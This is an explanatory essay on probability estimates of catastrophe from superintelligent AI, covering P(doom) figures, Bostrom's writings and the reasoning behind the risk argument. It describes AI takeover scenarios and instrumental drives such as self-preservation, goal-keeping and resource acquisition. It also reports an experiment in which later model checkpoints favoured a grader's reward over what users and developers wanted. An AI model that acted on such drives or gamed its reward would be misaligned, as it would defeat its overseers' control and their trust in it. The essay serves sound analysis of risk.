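# Quantitative and qualitative estimates of the risk from superintelligent AI

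## What do people mean when they estimate the risk from superintelligent AI?

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters have argued for more than two decades about how likely such a system is to lead to disaster for humanity. Some give a probability. Others argue from premises, describe a possible course of events, or use words such as "plausible" and "likely". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known writers on the subject, made both quantitative and qualitative estimates between 2002 and 2026.

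These estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to), agreed with Coxon in a post reprinted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). Hubinger wrote that people at the company "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

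In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) reported that Coxon's post drew over 150 million views within two days. She complained that the post was vague and gave regulators nothing to act on. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's reply as a blunder, or as "fear marketing" by a company weeks away from going public. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, sided with Hubinger. He told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought complete extinction was too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he did think it was worth debating AI-caused disasters such as attacks on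 critical infrastructure.

Part of the disagreement was about what a figure like 10% means. Axios suggested that people inside a lab can use it as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear the same odds from an aircraft maker's head of safety. Some people who have long worried about AI also dislike how casually insiders use these numbers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticizes people for "ghoulishly trading p(doom) numbers at parties" as though the numbers came from a science fiction story.

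### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI well beyond that level, and most estimates in this field concern either superintelligence or the transition to it from AGI. Hubinger's estimate is an example. Manx Radio quotes him as calling the risk from present models low and worrying about AI that uses its own abilities to build a smarter version of itself.

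An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as an existential outcome, even though everyone might survive it. They class a disaster that affects about a tenth of the world's population as "catastrophic" if civilisation could eventually recover, so a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people may not count as existential.

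AI takeover means that AI systems that do not share human values govern the world, whether or not people die. The usual worry is that this could happen through misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI pursues and those its makers or humanity would want. People can also misuse an obedient AI, for instance to make a biological weapon, and Grey and Segerie add harms that emerge from the way AI changes economies and institutions, even if no single system misbehaves. An estimate of "the risk from AI" may cover all of these dangers or only misalignment, and speakers often don't specify which.

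Numerical estimates of this risk are subjective probabilities, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that express a person's degree of belief. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance is about as confident of it as she would be of drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. The estimates are not frequencies, because nobody has observed a series of civilisations that built superintelligence and recorded how many survived.

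### Ways of stating a risk

The statements of that September already show most of the forms an estimate can take. Hubinger gave a single number, or strictly a lower bound, since "more than 10%" is compatible with 11% and with 90%. (The headline of Maxwell's article dropped the "more than".)

Other people give a range, which can mean different things. Hinton usually gives 10–20% as a rough statement of his own belief. Holden Karnofsky, who formerly ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a range in August 2022 to show which opinions he found reasonable. He had little sympathy for anyone who thought that, if developers built transformative AI very soon, the odds of an AI takeover would be below 10% or above 90%. He was commenting on overconfidence, not giving his own estimate.

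A ranking compares dangers without measuring any of them. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the fears are misplaced, called AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This gives an upper bound only to a reader who already has an estimate for nuclear war. Coxon ranked AI above all other human activities: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." His "level of danger" presumably combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. In 2023, hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement ranks priorities, and a person could sign it while believing extinction is very unlikely.

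Probability words are even less precise. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, as writing that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Taken literally, "could" means only that this is possible. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined the board of its nonprofit parent that same week, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that in that case "most people could die". "Expect" suggests that he puts the probability of losing control above one half, but "could" doesn't indicate how likely mass death would then be.

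Finally, a person can describe a scenario, meaning a course of events that could lead to an outcome, without giving it a probability. One example, in outline, is the fear that AI will improve AI faster than anyone can understand or contain. By contrast, according to the BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), Hubinger gave a probability but did not spell out how the killing would happen.

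Estimates with numbers in them are usually no better grounded than those without. They can come from judgement alone, and the people who give them tend to admit it. In August 2026 Hinton told CNN, as Scribner reports, that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Some figures involve a little arithmetic. In July 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio arrived at about 20% partly from two other judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI or its users would then turn the technology against humanity at scale.

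Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" is a hunch, but it is still meaningful. A reader learns something about his beliefs from it that they wouldn't learn from "could", and somebody who believes 1% knows that she disagrees with him. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, concludes that such a figure is meaningless because it is "a hunch with a percent sign", but that doesn't follow. How reliable these hunches are is a separate question.

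### Outcome, period and condition

People who give different probabilities for the risk from superintelligent AI only really disagree if they are estimating the same thing. A probability needs an outcome (what happens), a period (by when) and a condition (what the speaker takes as given).

Shendruk's own article shows how quickly an estimate's time frame can change in retelling. She quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade", which from September 2026 means by 2036, but then restates it as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". Coxon, not Hubinger, had written of "the end of the decade", and he gave no number. Combining the two posts produces a much more alarming claim than Hubinger's.

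People drop or add conditions even more easily when they repeat an estimate. Maxwell introduces Hubinger's figure as the chance that AI kills everyone "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's post doesn't include that condition. His 10% already allows for the possibility that safeguards arrive and work, so his estimate for a world without proper safeguards would presumably be higher. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, makes a different mistake. He takes Hubinger to mean a narrow class of present-day systems, programs that consult a language model, have hacking tools and run for days without supervision, and replies that such programs cannot become superintelligent on their own. Hubinger had called the risk from existing models low, and his figure is about the systems that come after them. Newport's argument may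 still be a good reason to doubt that superintelligence is coming soon.

The most important condition is whether anyone builds superintelligence at all. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens, and it connects to the overall figure by a simple product:

P(superintelligence kills everyone) = P(someone builds it) × P(it kills everyone, if someone builds it)

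Two people can both estimate about a 10% chance that superintelligence kills everyone within ten years, even though one thinks it is nearly four times as deadly as the other does. The first might think superintelligence has a 25% chance of arriving in that time and a 40% chance of killing everyone if it does. The second might think it has a 90% chance of arriving and an 11% chance of killing everyone if it does.

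### Christiano's answers of 2023

People often asked Christiano for the probability of "a really bad outcome from AI". In April 2023 he replied that the question had many versions with different answers, and he declined to give a single number. The figures below are his estimates as of that date.

| Outcome | Probability | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those AIs build later |
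| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The ten years start when someone builds it, so the estimates in the second and third rows are conditional on it being built and don't predict when that will happen.

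He gave takeover a 22% probability and the death of most humans through takeover 11%, so most people survive in about half of the takeovers he imagined. He thought takeover was bad in expectation because humanity would have given up control over its destiny, but he allowed that the result might not be "an objectively terrible future". Nearly half of his 20% probability of mass death, 9 percentage points, comes from scenarios without a takeover. He labelled mass death "extinction" but defined it as the death of most humans, so nothing in the list corresponds exactly to Hubinger's "all humans".

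Christiano's 7% for later takeovers has no time limit ("some day further down the line"), but it still counts toward a ten-year total. He probably wouldn't have minded this inconsistency, since he asked readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures" and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his job, and he advised readers not to defer to him even on that.

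On 3 May 2023, Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) reported Paul Christiano's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. The same day, the Independent ran a headline giving a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". The two figures are compatible because they refer to different outcomes. Fortune's is close to his 11% estimate for death through takeover, and the Independent's is close to his 46% estimate for an irreversibly worse future.

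In a September 2026 post about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The 15% does not mean he had become less worried since giving his earlier figure of 46%, because the new estimates run from a calendar date and cover only three years, during which powerful AI may or may not arrive. They also imply that the annual risk rises from 4% in the first year to roughly 6% in each of the next two, and he called the risk "acute". He again described the numbers as subjective beliefs and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable ones.

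### The spread of P(doom) figures

Few people have set out their beliefs in such detail. Most published figures are called P(doom), an informal term for someone's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term goes back at least to a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong and became common in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

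Published estimates range from below 0.01% to 99.99%. LeCun gave the lower figure in April 2024, saying the risk was smaller than that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave the higher one. The estimates between these extremes differ more than they appear to. ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations, includes Elon Musk's exchange with Senator Ted Cruz, and *Fortune* quotes Hinton from a 2025 interview. The table lists Musk's and Hinton's figures with three others, in order of date.

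| Speaker and date | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2025 | "20% likely, maybe 10%" | Killer robots annihilate humanity (the senator's wording) | 5 to 10 years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2025 | 10–20% | AI becomes much smarter than people and takes control | None stated | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated |
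| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher, October 2026 | 50% | "Doom" | None stated | Someone creates superintelligence |

Irving's 50% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" could reflect the same beliefs. Amodei's 25% and a much lower estimate for extinction could too, since things can go very badly without causing extinction.

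Hinton's 10–20% range has been attached to two different events. In the 2025 interview he spoke of AI taking over and called the number a "wild guess". The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* attributes the same range to him as the chance of human extinction within three decades. He may have used it for both, but Christiano's 2023 estimates for takeover and extinction differed by a factor of two. In June 2024, Hinton put his independent impression of the danger above 50%, and his view after taking other people's opinions into account at 10–20%. Newspapers usually print the lower figure beside his name.

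## How large has Bostrom said the threat is?

Several figures in Bostrom's writings are easily mistaken for his estimate of the risk from AI. Only one of them is his own opinion, a 2002 estimate that covers existential risks of every kind.

### The 25% of 2002

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) surveyed the possible kinds of existential catastrophe and estimated their combined probability. His "subjective opinion" was that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided", and he added that the best estimate might be considerably higher. So 25% is a lower bound, like Hubinger's "more than 10%". Bostrom gave no end date for it, although in the next paragraph he discussed the greatest risks over "a couple of centuries or less".

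Bostrom's total includes disasters that people survive. He sorted existential disasters into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (humanity lives on but never develops much further), shrieks (an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a tiny part of what would have been desirable) and whimpers (a slow, irreversible loss of the things we value). Advanced technology proving too hard to develop would count as a crunch. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but he gave shrieks "substantial probability".

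The 25% is Bostrom's overall judgement after weighing several arguments, and nobody else can recompute it. He described a direct method, which is to assign a probability to each kind of disaster, add them up and subtract the sum from one to get the chance of success. But he published no probabilities for the separate disasters, only rough rankings within each group. He also considered indirect arguments, several of which he found inconclusive. The absence of visible aliens might mean that technological civilisations tend to destroy themselves, or that intelligent life hardly ever evolves. He thought it a mistake to apply the Doomsday argument, which infers a short future for humanity from how early we seem to live among all the humans who will ever exist. His own simulation argument did make him more pessimistic. He also warned against taking comfort from humanity's long record of survival,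 because people can only find themselves on a planet where their ancestors survived.

The paper gives no separate probability for AI, but it does rank it against other threats. Bostrom listed eleven possible causes of extinction, roughly in order of probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. If each of those three was at least as likely as AI to cause extinction, and only one cause can do so, then AI accounted for at most a quarter of his extinction risk. I would not rely on that inference, and he would probably object to it, since he offered the ranking as a basis for discussion and not as a firm assertion. The ranking also covers only extinction. "Flawed superintelligence" appears again among the "shrieks", where an AI takes over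 and pursues the wrong goals without necessarily killing everyone.

A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote about superintelligence alone and described the danger qualitatively. He said that a superintelligence "may become unstoppably powerful" and that it is therefore crucial to give it human-friendly motivations. "May", like Samuel Marks's "could", doesn't indicate how likely Bostrom thought this outcome was.

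### The estimates of other people

After 2002, most of the numbers in Bostrom's work come from other people. In a 2007 talk, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*, he introduced the subject with "some recent opinions", starting with that of the astronomer Martin Rees. Bostrom said he wanted to show that at least some people thought existential risk was worth taking seriously.

The following year he helped to collect opinions himself. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported an informal survey of people attending a conference in Oxford that July. (Anders Sandberg was his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed.) The participants gave their best guesses of the chance that various disasters would happen before 2100. These are some of the median answers:

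| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons based on molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| The biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All causes together | – | – | 19% |

The 5% for AI is more relevant because it estimates the probability that superintelligent AI causes human extinction before 2100. It already accounts for the chance that nobody builds such an AI by then. A participant who gave 5% and thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving this century would have put the risk at about 10% if it did arrive.

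In the AI row, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, while for natural pandemics the median for extinction is a hundred times smaller than the median for a billion deaths. Participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone. This is only suggestive, because the medians come from separate questions and may not describe any one person's beliefs.

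Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, although some people may have meant them as zero. They expected bias because the questions split the risk into separate causes, which tends to make people give higher probabilities, and because vivid disasters come to mind easily. They plotted the individual answers but didn't say how many people replied. The participants were also hardly a neutral sample, since they had chosen to spend several days at a conference on global catastrophes.

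The 19% was the participants' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100, which Bostrom was only reporting. His own 25% covered every kind of existential disaster and had no deadline, so the 19% is not a downward revision of it.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) returned to the total existential risk from all causes. He described other people's estimates, calling 10–20% for this century "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue". He warned that such estimates inevitably rely heavily on subjective judgement, and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower.

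The evidence that the range is typical is thin. In a footnote, Bostrom cited two figures. The first was 19%, from the informal survey he and Sandberg had run at his own conference. The second came from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year in order to set a discount rate. Over a century that compounds to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Both figures are for extinction, whereas Bostrom was writing about the broader category of existential risk. The 2013 range also isn't independent support for the 2008 survey, because it is partly based on that survey.

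Bostrom named advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence as significant sources of danger, but he didn't estimate how much each contributed to the total. He thought most of the risk might lie in "rather speculative scenarios" for which no rigorous method could give a precise probability. He still didn't consider the risk negligible. By probability he meant roughly the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have on present evidence, and he compared the situation to standing outside a cave that might contain a lion, which is unsafe to enter even if it turns out to be empty.

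### The survey with Vincent Müller

Bostrom's other survey was about AI in particular. In 2012 and 2013 he and the philosopher Vincent Müller wrote to about 550 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. About 170 replied.

Most of the survey's questions were about timing. In the main one, which Bostrom quoted in a TED talk, respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% probability that human-level machine intelligence would exist. In another, they assumed that such machines would exist at some point and estimated how they would affect humanity in the long run. They divided 100% among five answers, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", where "extremely bad" meant existential catastrophe. On average, they gave "extremely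 bad" 18%.

The questions behind this 18% and the 5% from 2008 differ too much for the increase to show growing alarm. The earlier participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, whether or not anyone built superintelligence. The later respondents assumed human-level AI would exist, had no deadline, and could include catastrophes short of extinction. All three differences should make the later estimate higher, even if nobody had become more worried.

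The 18% average combines figures of around 20% from the philosophers and the AGI researchers with figures of around 7% from the two groups closer to mainstream technical AI. About two thirds of the replies came from the more worried groups, so the average depends a good deal on whom Müller and Bostrom asked and who replied.

### What *Superintelligence* puts in numbers

Bostrom (2014) presented these results in the opening chapter of *Superintelligence* and warned readers not to make too much of them. He thought superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI sooner than the respondents expected. He also had a more polarised view of the consequences, and considered an extremely good or an extremely bad outcome somewhat more likely than a balanced one. On the natural reading, this gives the two extremes a combined probability above one half. It is the closest he came in the book to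 estimating the risk, but it doesn't tell us much about catastrophe, because he didn't say how he would divide that probability between the good extreme and the bad one.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives no overall probability of catastrophe. Its central claim about danger is that existential catastrophe is a plausible "default outcome" of creating superintelligence, meaning roughly what to expect if nobody solves the problem of controlling it. "Plausible" has no agreed numerical value, and the claim covers only the case where the control problem goes unsolved, which Bostrom wrote the book partly to help people avoid.

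In the preface to *Superintelligence*, reprinted in a blogger's selection called *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence*, Bostrom admits that many of the book's points "are probably wrong". He says that he deliberately placed each of the book's qualifiers, which range from "possibly" and "might" to "very likely" and "almost certainly". But he adds that these individual hedges are not enough, and that readers should also allow for the chance that the whole book is "seriously wrong and misleading".

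So a "very likely" in the middle of the book expresses high confidence in one claim, provided that the surrounding framework is about right, and Bostrom warns in the preface that it may not be. Readers can rank the qualifiers, since "almost certainly" is stronger than "probably", but they can't multiply them to get an overall probability, because Bostrom doesn't give them numerical values. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does define its terms this way, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Despite the warning in his preface, Bostrom thought the alternative views in the literature were substantially worse than his own, including the view that people could ignore superintelligence for the time being.

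The numbers in the book mostly measure things other than the size of the threat, such as computing power. Bostrom asked whether programmers could get human-level AI by simulating the evolution of nervous systems. He estimated that simulating a billion years of it in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. He concluded that even a century of such progress would not close the gap. By his own figures, a century would just reach the bottom of the range, and the top would take more than 180 years. A reader can check and correct this calculation, but it covers only one route to human-level AI and doesn't estimate what the AI would do.

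He also wrote that if programs for the board game Go kept improving at their current rate, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, less than two years after the book came out.

His largest numbers measure what humanity stands to lose. Assuming that no aliens have claimed the accessible universe, he estimated that a mature civilisation could use its resources to carry out at least 10⁸⁵ computations. Simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 10²⁷ over a hundred-year life, so at least 10⁵⁸ such lives could exist. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom had already given a much more cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, counting only biological humans living on Earth. The two totals differ by a factor of 10⁴², mainly because one includes space settlement and simulated minds. Neither total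 affects the probability of catastrophe, and a reader who finishes the book with a sense of enormous danger may be responding to the size of the stakes.

In the final chapter, Bostrom compares humanity to many children, each of whom can set off a bomb, and says that the chances that they will all have the sense to put it down "seem almost negligible". This phrase is easy to misread in the same way. Bostrom was judging whether everyone would show restraint, and he thought that somebody would almost certainly build superintelligence. That is the first factor in the product from the previous section, P(someone builds it). He left open the other factor, the chance that catastrophe follows.

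### From the book to 2026

*The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a profile in The New Yorker, noted that Bostrom rarely makes concrete predictions, and he has mostly kept to that. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, recalls that he told *Business Insider* in 2019 that AI was "a bigger threat to human existence than climate change". That doesn't necessarily mean he thought the threat was large, because in the 2002 ranking he had put runaway global warming last of the eleven causes of extinction, below an asteroid impact. By 2025 he was telling *The London Standard* that "It's all happening now" and that the world seemed to be on the way to AGI, which is a claim about the speed of progress.

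Some headlines have attributed numbers to Bostrom that he didn't give. European Business Magazine titled an interview with him *AI Will Kill 90% of Humans by 2045 Unless We Act Now*, with his name and a colon in front, as if he had said it. Neither the 90% nor the year 2045 appears in his answers. He spoke of a "non-trivial probability" that the questions raised by powerful AI would become pressing within just a few years, which is a statement about timing and includes no death toll.

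Bostrom's tone has become more hopeful. In the WIRED interview *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, Levy described him as a former "doomer godfather" and asked what had changed. "I call myself a fretful optimist," Bostrom replied, adding that his excitement was consistent with "the real possibility of things going wrong". He didn't say that he now thought catastrophe less likely, and his enthusiasm for the technology doesn't imply it. In 2002, in the same paper that contains the 25% figure, he already argued that getting superintelligence early was desirable because it would help to reduce other existential risks.

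The occasion for the interview was *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which contains more numbers than anything else he has written on the subject. He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence from the standpoint of people alive today, and the risk of catastrophe is an input to his calculation. He runs his models with starting risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%. He calls some of the values he tried "perhaps unrealistically extreme", and he does not adopt any of the seven as his own estimate.

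In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. That figure is the highest risk worth accepting under the model's assumptions, not an estimate of the actual risk. Levy understates Bostrom's point when he summarises the paper as saying that "a small chance" of annihilation might be worth taking, since Bostrom argues that even a large chance might be.

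The other number, 50%, is an average that Bostrom never prints. In a later model, the decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the new system is and treats seven starting values as equally likely. They average exactly 50% because Bostrom chose values that mirror each other around it (1% and 99%, 5% and 95%, 20% and 80%), so the average doesn't show that he puts the risk at one half. He calls this starting point "agnostic". It also describes the system before the last stretch of safety work, so in the model people normally face a lower risk at launch.

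Speaking for himself, Bostrom says that launching superintelligence "entails substantial risk". He evidently doesn't share the near-certainty of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because he calls them "extremely pessimistic". These remarks are compatible with a very wide range of probabilities. In 2002 he also called the total risk "substantial" and put it at 25% or more, but nothing in the new paper suggests that he still attaches that number to the word, or that he would for the risk from AI alone.

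### What one can attribute to him

In 2002, Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total existential risk below 25%. The date matters when citing this figure because he was writing before deep learning. In 2013 he reported other people's range without restating his own figure, so he may have since raised or lowered it.

The 25% covers existential risks of all kinds, so it can't serve as a minimum for AI. A person could accept it while putting the risk from AI at 1% and attributing the rest to nuclear war and nanotechnology. For AI alone, these works contain no probability from Bostrom himself, only qualitative statements: that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, that the risk of launching superintelligence is substantial, and that things may also go extremely well. The 5% comes from participants at a 2008 conference, and the 18% comes from respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey.

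## How does the case for danger work without numbers?

Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome comes from chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, "Is the default outcome doom?" He gives reasons for the claim but doesn't lay them out as a formal argument. The philosopher John Danaher did that on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. In outline, the argument goes like this:

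1. The first superintelligence may gain the power to shape the future of life on Earth.
2. It could easily have final goals very different from human ones. (A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake.)
3. It would likely have reasons to acquire resources without limit, as a means to its final goals.
4. Human beings consist of useful resources, such as atoms, and need many more to survive.
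5. The first superintelligence could therefore have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

The words "may", "could easily" and "would likely" are Bostrom's own. The "could" in the conclusion is Danaher's.

The claim that an AI would seek resources whatever its goals has a few exceptions. An AI that cared about people in the right way would leave them their food, land and air, because it would value what they do with them. Bostrom therefore needs the premise about different goals to show that the first superintelligence might not care about people in this way.

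### Why the premises support "could" better than "probably"

The premises describe one coherent way for catastrophe to happen, which is enough to show that it could. Showing that it probably will also requires showing that the alternatives are less likely. "May" doesn't help with that, because it fits almost any probability. "Would likely" is stronger, but all the premises have to be true, so this route to catastrophe can't be more probable than its least probable step.

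In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained that people often discuss such arguments as if they showed that disaster was likely, when they only show that it is possible. He thought Bostrom encouraged this. Bostrom argues that doom is a plausible outcome, but he titled the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?", and his book has no matching chapter called "Is the default outcome utopia?" The complaint is partly fair, because readers tend to remember the word "default" even though Bostrom did write "plausible".

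People also easily drop the hedges when they restate the argument, and Bostrom himself has done so. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom wrote that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal "would want to take the resources we depend on". Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, put the argument into formal notation, and in his version a superintelligence simply has the means to bring any resource on Earth under its control. Readers will find these versions more alarming than the original.

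### Would it have the power?

Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. An AI that became superintelligent by improving itself might get far ahead of every rival before anyone could respond.

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that more intelligence would bring so much power. He pointed out that elephants have far bigger brains than mice but not far more power over the world. He also argued that running a mind faster only saves time, since a slower machine could eventually do the same work.

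The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that speed is dangerous because it saves time. AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. But MIRI also concedes that if a discovery requires a particle accelerator, thinking faster doesn't help much with building it. The reply is a good argument that such speed may make AI dangerous, but to show that it would, one would need to know how much of science, or of a conflict with humanity, consists of thinking.

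There is now some evidence about the speed of self-improvement. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview covered by The News International that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

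Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI may be contributing a lot just to keep progress steady. But neither statement is about an AI that does the research without people, which is the case Bostrom had in mind. Even a large speed-up wouldn't show that one system could get far ahead of the others, because competing labs would be using AI in the same way.

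### Would it have the wrong goals?

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the premise about goals the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man's preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could likewise devote itself to calculating the digits of pi.

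The thesis is a reply to people who expect any sufficiently intelligent being to become wise and kind. It doesn't predict which goals real systems will have, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it is a claim about logical possibility. Goertzel thought this made it nearly irrelevant. He wrote that the laws of physics also allow your head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken, and nobody spends much time worrying about that. People will build and teach the first superintelligence, so its mind won't be a random draw from all possible minds.

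Another of Bostrom's arguments bears on how likely the danger is. He thought it would probably be easier to build an AI that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This was reasonable in 2012, if one imagined programmers writing an AI's goals by hand, but it is less obviously true of systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing.

Davis rejected the idea that ethics is an especially hard problem for AI. Bostrom had worried that an AI might be extremely good at manipulating people. Davis replied that a good manipulator has to understand what people consider moral, and he couldn't see what would be technically difficult about getting an AI with that understanding to follow human morality. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people who have died, so that the AI can't change their minds, and telling it not to do anything that most of them would have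 seriously disapproved of. He offered this as a minimum standard that would rule out exterminating or enslaving us, not as a full theory of ethics.

MIRI's best reply is that understanding a motive is different from having it. A detective can work out what a murderer wants without wanting it too. Timing is also a problem. If programmers install Davis's rule before the AI is intelligent, they have to define "disapproved of" themselves and may get it wrong. If they wait until the AI can understand the rule, they need some other reason to trust it in the meantime. Mistakes about ethics are also harder to notice than mistakes about vision, for example, because people disagree about the right answers and an AI with bad ethics may still work well.

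Davis now looks right about understanding. Even MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) grants that an AI can answer an ethics test the way its developers want. The remaining dispute is whether AI systems act on what they understand.

Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested something close to this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, in which a grader scored the model's answers and training made high-scoring behaviour more common. They taught each version that the grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

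Each version had learned what both sides wanted, so the result looks more like a change in what the model acts on than a gap in its knowledge. That supports MIRI's reply to Davis. But the experiment included no safety training, so it can't show how well such training would counteract the effect. It also doesn't show whether a model that tries to please its grader would keep doing so once it was much more capable, or whether it would harm people to get a better score.

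### Would it take what we need?

Bostrom calls the premise about resources the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Even a modest-sounding goal may have no natural stopping point. An AI that only had to make 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't conflict with its goals.

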